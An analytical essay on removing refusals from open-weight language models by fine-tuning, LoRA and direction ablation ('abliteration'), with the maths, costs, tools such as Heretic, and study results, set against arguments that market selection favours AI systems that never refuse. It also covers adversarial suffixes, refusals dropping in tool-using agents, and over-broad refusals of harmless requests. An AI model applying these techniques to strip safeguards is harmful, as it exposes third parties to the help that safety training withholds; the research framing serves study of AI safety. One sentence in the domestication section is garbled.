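# Removing Refusals from Open-Weight Models, and What It Means for Competition between AI Systems

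## Refusals, released weights and the argument from competition

Refusal removal means altering a language model so that it stops declining its users' requests. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, can attempt it, and several developers publish their models' weights for download. Altered copies circulate widely. They are relevant to the argument that AI systems that sometimes refuse will lose out to systems that never do, because people prefer tools that obey. One reply is that refusals matter little to competition between models with published weights, since users who dislike the refusals can remove them.

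### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions that uses a text to predict what comes next. The weights are the numbers the network multiplies by. A model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up a file of about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. That file contains everything the model has learnt, including grammar, chemistry, French and when to refuse a request.

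Developers train a model to refuse requests late in the process. They begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict an enormous quantity of text and its weights are adjusted slightly to reduce its errors. The resulting model continues the text it is given and has no consistent tendency to refuse. Given a question about picking locks, it may continue with an answer or with four more questions, as if from a quiz, because the training text contains both patterns.

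Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. The developer first trains it on example conversations, some of which pair an unwelcome request with a polite refusal. In preference training, human raters, or a second model working from written guidelines, then compare answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind of answer more probable, including refusals where the guidelines favour them. The model learns to refuse requests that resemble those in the examples, but it sometimes refuses too broadly. For instance, it may treat a programmer's question about how to kill a process as a request about violence.

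A refusal here means that a model declines a request it could carry out. Post-training that teaches a model to refuse leaves most of its underlying knowledge in place. The refusals are also in the same file as everything else, so there is no separate module to lock.

That is why it matters who has the file. A closed model, such as Claude or the leading GPT models, runs only on servers that its developer controls or licenses, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface. The developer can change the model overnight for everyone and filter what goes in and what comes out. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. Examples include Meta's Llama models and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The developer cannot recall the copies, and although a licence may forbid certain changes, it does not make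 them technically impossible.

### Whose wishes a model serves

A principal is a party whose instructions the model should follow. Most chat products have several: the model's developer, the business that builds a product on the model, and the user.

*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) gives the narrow definition of alignment that much of the later debate relies on. An AI is aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition concerns motive, not competence, so an assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its operator likes them is still aligned. The assistant also doesn't need to work out what is right in general. This aim is called intent alignment. Value alignment is the more ambitious aim that an AI act on good values, which may require it to refuse a principal.

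Suppose a landlord asks a model to draft a letter telling a tenant that she has no right to contest her eviction, though he knows she does. A model aligned with the landlord's intent might first warn him that such letters can land him in court, because he would presumably want to know, but it will write the letter if he still wants it. A value-aligned model declines because the letter would cheat the tenant out of her home.

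A model can refuse the landlord without being value-aligned, because the developer may rank above the user. Suppose the developer has told the model never to help anyone deceive people about their legal rights. A model that does not care about the tenant, and tries only to do what the developer wants, would also refuse, and the landlord could not tell its refusal from that of a value-aligned model. Publishing the weights changes the ranking, because whoever runs the model can then overrule the developer.

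*Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, a 2024 forum post, predicts that developers of the first AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems that match people across most mental work) will aim to make them follow instructions, partly because this avoids having to specify human values precisely. A later post by the same author, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, says this is already developers' main target in practice. This is one observer's reading of the industry, but it fits the commercial incentives that the selection argument is about.

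### The selection argument

The selection argument claims that competition favours AI systems that never refuse their principals over systems that sometimes do. In premises:

1. Buyers want their tasks done.
2. A refusal leaves a task undone.
3. Buyers can switch to a system that would have done it.
4. So, other things equal, systems that refuse lose market share to systems that do not.

This argument comes from work that is not mainly about refusals. Paul Christiano, who once ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, has long asked that aligned AI be competitive, meaning about as capable and as cheap as the best AI anyone could build by any means. His reason is that no developer can stick to a safety method alone if it makes their AI much less competitive. Whoever accepts the most risk will build the most efficient systems unless everyone agrees to hold back, and such agreements are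 hard to enforce within one country and harder between countries. In *Current work in AI alignment*, Christiano (2020) discusses this disadvantage as an "alignment tax" and describes ways to reduce it, such as designing algorithms that are easier to align.

But Christiano's tax covers only what it takes to get an AI to try to do what its operator wants. An AI that did this perfectly would write the landlord's letter if the landlord were its operator. The selection argument uses his idea that virtues lose out when they put an AI at a disadvantage, but applies it to refusing such requests, which his definition doesn't include.

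One can reject the demand for competitiveness. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith counts the problem as solved even without "fully competitive safety", which would mean scaling up AI in competition with extremely incautious actors, and he is willing to give up some of the benefits of AI for the sake of safety. This is a sensible view about what to aim for, but it doesn't change the prediction about markets.

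The evolutionary version comes from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Hendrycks borrows three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, their traits carry over to later generations, and some variants multiply faster than others. AI systems meet all three. Hendrycks argues that companies and governments will adopt the most effective agents, and that those agents will tend to "follow weak moral constraints" because an agent with weak constraints has more options. A disposition to refuse is a moral constraint, or at least works like one. Hendrycks also concludes that the most influential AIs will be selfish, but the selection argument doesn't depend on that stronger claim.

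The same worry applies to attempts to shape the character of AI systems. MacAskill and Davidson (2026) argue in *The importance of AI character* that it matters greatly how obedient, honest or altruistic these systems are. According to *AI character is a big deal*, Forethought's newsletter version of the paper, the core counterargument is that competitive pressures will erase the effects of any choices about character made today. MacAskill and Davidson reply, among other things, that competition constrains these choices only loosely, and that some changes have large benefits and small drawbacks.

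How much room competition leaves for refusals depends on the competitive penalty, which is the value that buyers, and so the developer, lose because the model refuses. Suppose a firm sends a model 10,000 requests a month, each worth 5 dollars when done, and the model refuses 20 of them. The penalty is 100 dollars a month. A rival model never refuses but fails at one more request in every hundred. By switching, the firm would gain 100 dollars and lose about 500, so it stays. The penalty would be larger for a security company that attacks its clients' networks to test them and has dozens of requests refused every day. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the condition "other things equal". The argument is strong only where refusals are frequent and the rivals are nearly as good.

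The second premise is also false for some buyers. A bank that gives its customers a chatbot does not want it to write erotica for them or advise them on hiding income, so the bank considers the chatbot to be working properly when it refuses. The bank's preference matters here because the bank pays for the chatbot, even though its customers use it.

### The objection from domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich grant that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions but deny that Hendrycks's conclusion follows, because the conditions are only a bare minimum. Following the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, they hold that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, and they consider AI development a marginal case on most of them. Companies copy features from their rivals, so lines of descent mix. New versions arrive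 in large, designed steps, whereas biological evolution mostly proceeds by small variations. Most importantly, the people who select among AI systems have foresight.

Dogs illustrate why foresight matters. They vary, inherit traits and breed at different rates, so they meet Lewontin's conditions. Blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures, but guided selection produces whatever traits the people guiding it want. Most dogs are friendly because humans decide which ones reproduce and tend not to breed those that bite. Boudry and Friederich call AI systems domesticated in this sense. GPT-5 followed GPT-4 because people at OpenAI decided what to build and release, not through unguided competition between models.

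Boudry and Friederich do not think fierce competition makes the selection blind again, and they offer two precedents. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. The second precedent is nuclear energy, where safety standards rose even though early critics expected competition to lower them.

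As a reply to Hendrycks this seems to me-too-quick readers to settle more than it does.

The selection argument predicts obedient machines rather than selfish ones, and domestication is how one would get them. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects the systems with "even a slight edge in serving us better" to multiply. They also warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", because people have bred dogs for viciousness, and an army that selects the most lethal targeting system has domesticated it too. In a plain-language companion essay, *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) goes further and writes that even hostile states would be badly served by AIs that refuse to cooperate whenever a request conflicts with the AI's own interests. He also wonders whether developers should aim for the submissiveness of the cow in Douglas Adams's novel that recommends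 cuts of itself to diners, an aim that would leave few refusals in place.

The objection is still right that selection depends on who the selectors are and what they want. If buyers value caution, or if regulators and courts punish its absence, refusals can be a competitive advantage. Boudry's evidence on buyers is mixed. He mentions users who complain that some chatbots have become so safe that they are boring, and the ridicule Google met when its image generator produced ethnically diverse Vikings. Such complaints do not show that users cancelled their subscriptions, but they do not suggest that the public wants more refusals.

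Aviation is also a weaker precedent here than it seems, because an airline passenger who prefers a safe aircraft is protecting himself. Refusing to write the landlord's letter protects the person who would lose her home, not the landlord. When refusals protect third parties, buyers have little selfish reason to pay for them, so the pressure for them has to come from elsewhere. Nuclear energy is a closer parallel because a reactor accident harms the neighbours, and Boudry gives much of the credit for safety there to public fear and the strict regulation that came with it.

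Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) describes a distinction drawn by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. In breeder scenarios, humans set the criteria and control reproduction, while in ecosystem scenarios, selection arises without human control. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders of complex systems can judge only outward behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry largely concedes this in *What Does AI Want?* but answers that dog breeders worked the same way for millennia. Their dispute is about hidden failures, whereas a customer sees a refusal within seconds, so if buyers dislike refusals, they can select against them very efficiently.

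Published weights fit the breeder scenario, but the developer is no longer the only breeder. Boudry and Friederich note that borrowing between lineages may become "especially promiscuous" where companies follow an open-source model. When a hobbyist strips the refusals from a downloaded model and uploads the result, a human has still chosen that copy, so the model has not gone feral.

### The removability argument

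The reply we began with, the removability argument, is that refusals can be removed cheaply from open models, so the competitive question matters only for closed frontier models, the most capable ones on sale. The version below is a reconstruction, and its wording is not any single author's.

1. Removing refusals from an open-weight model is cheap and costs the model little of its ability.
2. Those who want a model that does not refuse obtain one.
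3. So an open developer's choice about refusals hardly affects its competitive position.
4. Buyers of closed models cannot remove the constraints, so competition over refusals happens there.

If this is right, someone who fears that competition will erode refusals should watch the few developers that keep their weights closed, and worry much less about what open-weight developers train into their models.

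If refusals are easy to remove, users may drop the original model for an uncensored variant, a redistributed copy whose refusals someone has deliberately removed. The developer then loses nothing to a rival, but the copy that refuses still loses out to the copy that doesn't. This is the outcome the selection argument predicts, except that it happens between copies and much faster. Removability can therefore protect the developer's market share without protecting the refusals, so "moot" is a fair description of the threat to market share but a misleading one of the threat to refusals.

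Each premise could be false on its own, so the following sections test them one at a time. Whether refusals can be removed with little money, skill or loss of ability is a technical question. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model on examples of compliance or edit the weights directly, and all three quantities can be measured for each method. If any of them turned out to be large, part of the competitive penalty would return, since a buyer would then be choosing between a capable model that refuses and a damaged one that does not.

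The low cost of getting a model with its refusals removed does not show that people who want one will get one. Many people never change the settings on their phones. A company may want fewer refusals and still decline to build on a model that was modified by an anonymous stranger and comes with no support.

Any conclusion about the developer's competitive position also depends on an assumption about how open developers profit. A developer that wants its model to be widely used may not care which copy people run. But a developer that sells access to the model on its own servers is selling a closed product in that part of its business, because those customers get the original refusals and cannot edit them.

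Both parts of the claim about closed models are open to doubt. Buyers cannot change the weights, but they can write instructions, negotiate, or apply for verified access, a vendor's programme that gives vetted customers a closed model with fewer restrictions. A buyer who cannot change a closed model at all can still stop using it. If a closed model refuses the landlord's request and he downloads an uncensored variant of an open model instead, then open models compete with closed ones, and the argument should not treat them as separate contests.

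## How fine-tuning and direction ablation remove refusals

Two published kinds of methods remove refusals from an open-weight model. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on new examples until it complies. Direction ablation needs no further training. The person applying it finds a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies refusal, then changes the weights so that the pattern no longer forms.

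### Why a little more training is enough

Fine-tuning works the way post-training does, except that the user chooses the pairs of requests and answers. If θ stands for the weights, the aim is to find a change Δθ that minimises

Σ −log p(answer | request; θ + Δθ)

over all the pairs. The term −log p is large when the model gives the wanted answer a low probability, and it shrinks towards zero as that probability approaches 1. Nothing in the formula favours the developer's refusals over the user's answers.

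Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that a user needs far fewer examples to undo safety training than the developer used to carry it out. They fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo on at most 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. This largely undid the safety training in both models, which had used thousands or millions of examples. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten examples were enough, and the fine-tuning cost less than 20 cents. The altered models also complied with harmful requests that the examples had not covered.

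Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo without access to its weights, using a paid service in which customers uploaded examples and OpenAI did the training on its own machines. So in 2023 some buyers of a closed model could remove its refusals, which counts against the claim that such buyers cannot. Unlike a developer that has released its weights, a vendor of fine-tuning can screen the examples or withdraw the service.

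Screening fine-tuning data is difficult because examples with no explicitly toxic content can also weaken refusals. In another experiment, Qi and colleagues wrote ten such examples, designed to make the model put obedience first. After training on them, both models complied with almost any harmful request. Everyday instruction data, not chosen for this purpose, also weakened refusals somewhat. Qi and colleagues suggest that new training may overwrite what the model learnt earlier, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with training for harmlessness.

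In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) did the same to a model ten times the size of Qi's Llama. Adjusting all 70 billion weights takes a lot of expensive hardware. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this by freezing each original weight matrix W and training a small correction beside it, so that a layer computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. B is tall and thin, and A is short and wide. If W is 8,000 by 8,000, it has 64 million entries. If B is 8,000 by 10 and A is 10 by 8,000, together they have 160,000 entries, one four-hundredth as many.

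Lermen and colleagues used one graphics processor and less than $200 to cut the refusals of the 70-billion-parameter model to about one percent. On their own test set of 783 harmful requests, the original model refused 744 and the altered one refused 5. The altered model also refused 5 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, an existing test set. Their training examples contained nothing about copyright, but the altered model stopped refusing most copyright requests as well. Including those requests raised its refusal rate only to 1.9 percent.

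A small amount of fine-tuning can have a large effect partly because the model already learned about hacking and poisons in pretraining. The examples only have to change which of two familiar responses it gives, complying or refusing. The simplest change that fits ten different examples of compliance is presumably a general tendency to comply, which would explain why the effect spreads to requests outside the examples.

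Safety training also seems to change rather little in a model. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) summarises earlier work by Wei and colleagues, who traced safety behaviour to about 3 percent of a model's parameters, largely separate from those that make it useful. One of Lermen's comparisons also supports this. When the unaltered Llama models were given no standing instructions and the opening words of a compliant answer, models that had refused almost everything refused only 35 to 55 percent of the time. Much of the refusal therefore probably depended on how the model began its answer.

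### Activations and the residual stream

Direction ablation depends on how a model processes text. The model turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers called activations. Unlike the model's weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next, activations depend on the text. In Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with about 9 billion weights, the list for each token has 3,584 numbers.

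Each layer of the network reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result:

new x = x + (what the layer computes from x)

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Anything one layer adds to it is available to all later layers, and the model's next word depends on the final total.

A list of 3,584 numbers is also a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions. Many researchers who study the insides of language models assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. Moving the point in one direction might make the model's text more French, and moving it in another might make the text more cheerful. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked whether refusal has such a direction.

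They looked for it by subtracting averages. They ran a model on harmful requests and recorded its activations just after each request, where the model is about to start its answer. Then they did the same with harmless requests. If μ is the average activation for the harmful requests and ν is the average for the harmless ones, the candidate direction is

r = μ − ν

Any two requests differ in many ways, such as topic, length and tone. Averaging over many requests cancels most of these differences and leaves the ones that consistently separate the two groups.

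As an example with two dimensions instead of thousands, suppose the harmful requests average (1.6, 1.3) and the harmless ones average (1, 0.5). The difference is r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. In general, one divides r by its length to give it length 1.

Each layer and each position after the request gives a different r. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that best switched refusal off when removed and on when added, while otherwise changing the model's behaviour as little as possible.

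### Removing the direction

To see how much of r an activation x contains, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. This gives a single number, written r·x. Removing the direction means subtracting that much of r from x:

x′ = x − r(r·x)

If x = (2, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8) as before, then r·x = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the part of x that lies along r is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is the part of x at right angles to r, unchanged. This has no component along r, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

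Someone could carry out this subtraction at every layer each time the model runs. But the same result can come from a single change to the weights, because the residual stream is only a sum of what the model's parts write into it. If no part ever writes anything along r, the sum contains nothing along r either. For each matrix W whose output goes into the stream, the edit is

W′ = W − r rᵀW

This is the same subtraction applied to each column of W. If one column is (0, 5), then r·(0, 5) = 4, and the edited column is (0, 5) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−2.4, 1.8), which again has no component along r. The edited model is an ordinary file that anyone can copy and run like the original. This kind of editing is called abliteration, a term that now also covers edits aimed at broader refusal signals.

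The two forms are exactly equivalent in the models Arditi and colleagues studied, but not in every design. Young points out that some Gemma and OLMo models rescale a part's output before adding it to the stream, which can restore some of the removed direction. In the toy case, doubling only the second number turns (0.8, −0.6) into (0.8, −1.2), which has a component of −0.48 along r.

Abliteration needs less material than fine-tuning. Lermen and colleagues had to produce harmful answers for the model to imitate, while Arditi and colleagues needed only the requests.

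### What Arditi and colleagues found

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports tests of 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The unaltered models refused nearly all of the requests. After the refusal direction was removed, they refused less often and gave unsafe answers. One request was for a defamatory article claiming that an American president was addicted to heroin. Llama 3 8B declined at first, but after the ablation it wrote a tabloid exposé.

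The loss of refusals after a direction is removed is weak evidence by itself that the direction controls refusal, since damaging a model can disrupt many behaviours. Arditi and colleagues therefore also added the direction while the models read 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse them. When asked for three benefits of yoga, a Gemma model replied that the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Damage alone would not produce a fluent refusal of a harmless request.

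Another kind of attack makes a model comply with a harmful request by appending certain strings of apparent gibberish to it. In one small Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, Arditi and colleagues found that such a string strongly suppressed the refusal direction, while random strings of the same length did not. They tested only one string on one model, but the result is a further hint that the direction helps cause refusals.

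For the largest Llama 2 model, the edit's success depended heavily on the default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. On another set of 159 harmful requests, the edited model complied with 4.4 percent when it had the prompt and 62.9 percent when it did not. Anyone running the model themselves can leave the prompt out, so it is not much of an obstacle, but the difference does show that refusal has causes other than the direction the edit removes.

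Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and say they do not know what the direction represents. It could just as well represent "harm" or "danger" as refusal.

### One direction, or many?

Later researchers have disputed both the number of directions and the place from which one should measure them.

Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, they found cones of such directions. A cone contains a few basic directions and every mixture of them in positive proportions, so it contains infinitely many directions, each of which can mediate refusal. Young also cites their warning that two directions at right angles need not act independently when someone intervenes on them.

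Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance. Some concerned safety, such as hate speech or help with crime. Others concerned requests that were too vague to answer or that asked for something the model could not do. The directions were distinct, with a cosine similarity typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Yet adding any of them to the model's activations had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests of every sort, including harmless ones, and the choice of direction mainly changed how it refused.

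Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, isolated that difference in manner in Gemma-2-9B. They took questions about the model itself that it already declined, such as requests for its hidden instructions, and added the direction for harmful content. The model still declined, but its use of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from about 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. With only ten test questions, the exact figures deserve little weight, but random directions of the same strength produced no such rise.

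These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because refusal could be a single decision that many different directions can each control. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that adjusting a single dimension controls refusals that come from safety training, and that several distinct directions do this about equally well. But even five dimensions together do not reliably control refusal in general.

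When Joad and colleagues ablated the safety direction, safety refusals fell sharply, but the model still declined about 30 to 50 percent of the vague or impossible requests. Refusals matter for competition when a model declines something it could have done, and most of these were not of that kind. A user who asks a model without internet access to book a flight is better off hearing that it can't, so the remaining refusals look more like an advantage of the simple edit than a failure. Anyone who wants to suppress those too can apparently do so, since using a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal reduced non-compliance in every category.

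Some of the evidence against a single direction is weak, because a single direction can be spread over many coordinates. The toy direction (0.6, 0.8), for example, is spread over both of its coordinates. *Refusal Steering* (2025) finds that the numbers making up its steering vector for an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model decline gradually in size, with no sharp drop after the first few. This finding doesn't support the paper's conclusion that refusal is spread over many dimensions and not concentrated in one direction.

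The other dispute is about the meaning of zero. Ablation sets the component along r to 0, as though 0 meant "no refusal". Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, object that nothing guarantees this, because ordinary activations can lie far from the origin. In the toy case the average harmless request, (1, 0.5), has a component of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 along r. Setting that component to 0 therefore overshoots, and puts x where harmless requests don't usually lie. The correction is to add back the harmless average's share:

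x′ = x − r(r·x) + r(r·ν)

This moves (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, 0.2). The new component along r is 1, the same as for a typical harmless request. A function with a constant term like this one is called affine.

Arditi and colleagues' results indicate that the overshoot does little harm in many models. But in Hermes Eagle, which has a recurrent design unlike that of most chat models, Marshall and colleagues found that plain ablation produced strings of digits and stray letters, while the affine edit made the model comply in normal sentences. The affine view is therefore compatible with a single direction, and it explains why removing that direction sometimes breaks a model.

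### Recognising harm and refusing are separate

The evidence suggests that models that stop refusing harmful requests still distinguish them from harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose work *Minionese* also summarises, found a direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's request and a separate direction for refusal just before the answer starts. Some attacks removed the refusal but left the harmfulness signal in place.

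In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) found the same separation without editing the weights. They gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests with and without tools, which let a model issue commands to other software. The models with tools were also instructed to act. Every model refused less often with tools. The refusal rate fell from 94 percent to 10 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 94 percent to 78 percent for Gemma 4 12B.

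Rodríguez and colleagues could still use the models' activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in both settings, but the strength of the harm signal needed to trigger a refusal had changed. Showing the models the tools while telling them to reply in conversation was enough to lower refusals in all eight.

Researchers compute the "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. Because this compares types of request, the resulting direction may mix whether a request is harmful with whether the model refuses it. Rodríguez and colleagues avoided this problem by computing a second direction from harmful requests alone, comparing those the model refused with those it answered.

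It also means that a model's activations can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after the model stops refusing. In the earlier example of the landlord who wants to mislead his tenant about her rights, an edited model may write the letter while its activations still mark the request as harmful.

### Edits that do not look for a direction

Arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA) avoids assuming a particular shape for refusal, which researchers disagree about. It takes the outputs of selected weight matrices for harmful and harmless requests, then searches for a change to each matrix that keeps the outputs for harmless requests the same and moves the outputs for harmful requests towards them. ARA does not estimate r, and the search can use as many directions as it needs to meet these two conditions, up to a limit.

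The change has the same form as the one that Lermen and colleagues trained, a small correction to a large matrix. ARA shares features with both fine-tuning and direction ablation. Like fine-tuning, it relies on optimisation, but it targets the model's internal activity rather than the text of its answers, so it needs no examples of harmful answers.

Another recent method, by Nanfack and colleagues (2026), uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while moving it as little as possible. Subtracting averages accounts only for the centres of the two groups. Optimal transport also matches their shapes, which matters because later layers could still distinguish two groups with the same centre if one were long and thin and the other round.

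ARA's developer claims that it works best on the newest models, where the older edits often fail. That would be consistent with newer safety training spreading refusal more widely. Young compared five pairs of older and newer releases and did not find refusals uniformly harder to remove from the newer ones with either approach, though he ran ARA only once on most of the models. A difference between releases would not settle the dispute about geometry, because it might also come from their architecture or from later layers compensating for the edit.

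### What an edit leaves in place

These methods don't give a model new knowledge, and they generally preserve most of what it already had. Lermen and colleagues' altered Llama model scored 0.63 on a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 0.62 for the original. Arditi and colleagues found similarly small changes on most tests, but scores dropped consistently on one about common misconceptions.

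Removing refusals can make a model comply with more requests without making it much better at carrying them out. Young describes a 2026 study by Carleo and colleagues in which abliterated coding models complied with requests to plant security flaws in software, but how often they succeeded depended on their size. In another study he cites, by David and Gervais (2026), removing a single direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. A buyer who blames refusals for a model's poor performance may find that the model wasn't capable enough for the task.

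Dispositions other than refusal can also survive. Ko (2026), again in Young's summary, found that abliteration removed a model's refusals but not its bias about Taiwan, which depended on the script. A model can slant an answer, hedge it or leave things out without refusing, and an edit that targets refusal will not necessarily change those habits. Calling such a model "uncensored" therefore overstates what the edit does. If a developer has trained in a political slant, a user who removes the refusals may get a model that answers more questions with the same slant.

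Direction ablation can also change behavior other than refusals. Fafuła (2026) found that abliterated models made more optimistic decisions on a task that had never provoked a refusal. Preliminary experiments by Arditi and colleagues had suggested that a model's personality stays the same apart from the refusals.

Fine-tuning can change a model more than abliteration does, because its examples can teach a disposition as well as remove one. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples without toxic content that trained the model to put the user's instructions first. This is closer to changing whom the model serves than to removing its objections. Abliteration only removes the model's ability to refuse, which doesn't make it try to do what the user wants.

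## What removal costs in money, skill and ability

The removability argument assumes that removing refusals from an open-weight model is cheap and does little damage to its abilities. The edit takes computing time, labour and some expertise. The edited model may be less capable, and it may still refuse some requests. These two problems trade off against each other, since anyone can stop a model refusing by damaging it until it writes nonsense. A low refusal rate is therefore a good result only if the model still works.

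### Computing time, labour and expertise

Abliteration is even cheaper than the fine-tuning that cost Lermen and colleagues less than $200. Young used one H200, an Nvidia data-centre graphics processor, to edit models with 22 to 32 billion parameters. The search for a good edit took a median of 18 minutes for direction-based methods and 81 minutes for ARA, which uses optimisation instead of looking for a direction. At a rental price of $4 an hour, those searches would cost $1.20 and $5.40.

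Young used Heretic, an open-source program that keeps the labour small by automating the choice of which layers to edit and how strongly. Someone abliterating a model by hand has to make those choices themselves. Heretic tries many combinations, and for each one it counts the remaining refusals and measures how far the model has drifted from the original. The person running it doesn't need to understand the algebra.

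Expertise may still produce a better result. Young also tested eight abliterated models that other people had made from five of the same originals and published. Four of them refused less than his own best edit of the same model. For Qwen3.8-27B, the published copy refused 1.4 percent of harmful test requests, compared with 14.0 percent for Young's best copy. Average ability in those four copies stayed within a point of the originals. But they had drifted further from the originals than Young's copies had, so their makers may simply have accepted more change.

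Checking an edit can take longer than making it. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) estimates that a full set of ability tests on one 7-billion-parameter model takes four to six hours of processor time. The fastest of the four tools compared in the paper finished an edit in about two minutes. An uploader who skips the tests saves most of the time and leaves the people who download the model to discover any damage.

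### How many refusals survive

If ARA's developer is right that direction-based edits often fail on the newest models, the premise might have been true of models from 2024 but might now be ceasing to hold. Young tested this on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same family, published 9 to 23 months apart. He edited every model with ARA and with three direction-based methods, and used a fourth direction-based method on the pair of small models.

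Each search had a budget of 100 attempts. Young kept the attempt that left the fewest refusals on 100 practice requests, provided that it did not distort the model too much. He measured distortion on harmless requests, by comparing the probabilities the two models gave to the first token of the answer:

D = Σ P(i) log(P(i) / Q(i))

P(i) is the original model's probability of starting with token i, and Q(i) is the edited model's. Suppose the original starts with "Sure" 90 percent of the time and "Here" 10 percent of the time. D is about 0.07 if the edit changes these to 75 and 25 percent, and about 0.12 if it changes them to 70 and 30 percent. Young required an average of 0.1 or less over 100 requests.

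He then gave each model 972 harmful requests that he had held back from the search. WildGuard, a language model trained to classify such exchanges, labeled which answers were refusals. The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points.

| Older and newer release | Before editing | After direction-based edits (average) | After ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
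| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

After direction-based removal, the remaining refusal in the newer models ranged from 1 point lower to 37 points higher than in their predecessors. After ARA, it ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. Young concludes that removal did not become uniformly harder, because whether refusal rose or fell, and by how much, depended on the model pair and the method.

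Some of the increases also have other explanations. Before any editing, the newer large Qwen model already refused 13.1 points more than its predecessor, a larger gap than the 10.7 points that remained after the direction-based edits. In the Gemma pair, the direction-based increase came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled himself. On the public test sets, the newer Gemma model refused 6.8 points less than the older one after the edit.

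The OLMo pair is the best evidence that newer models can resist refusal removal. Before editing, the two models refused about equally often. One direction-based method cut the older model's refusal rate to 3.6 percent but the newer model's only to 65.0 percent, though ARA cut the newer model's to 10.8 percent. The best available edit matters more to the premise than the average one, because a person who wants a compliant model needs only one method that works. After Young's best edit of each, the newer models still refused between 0.6 percent (Gemma) and 18.0 percent (the small Qwen) of the requests.

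Young treats these results cautiously because he searched only once with each method on each of the larger models, so every ARA figure in the first four rows compares two single runs. When he repeated the searches on the small pair, the refusal rate changed in all ten cases, by a median of 9.4 points and once by 25.2. The 14.2-point ARA difference in the last row also disappeared in the second run. He estimated this variation in two ways, and only the OLMo increase stood out from it under both.

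This variation makes it harder for researchers to compare generations, but someone who only wants to remove the refusals can benefit from it by running the search again and keeping the better copy.

The refusal rates are also uncertain. Nobody checked WildGuard's labels by hand, and nobody has validated it on the output of edited models. Each model gave one answer of at most 512 tokens per request, with its reasoning mode turned off. Young describes his figures as upper bounds on how much refusal survives editing, since a more determined editor could search for longer or accept more distortion.

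A moderate increase in distortion does not always reduce refusals. The simplest direction-based edit failed on Gemma-4-31B, which refused 89.3 percent of the requests before the edit and 90.1 percent after it. In that search, no attempt brought refusals on the practice requests below 98 percent until the distortion reached thirty times the cap.

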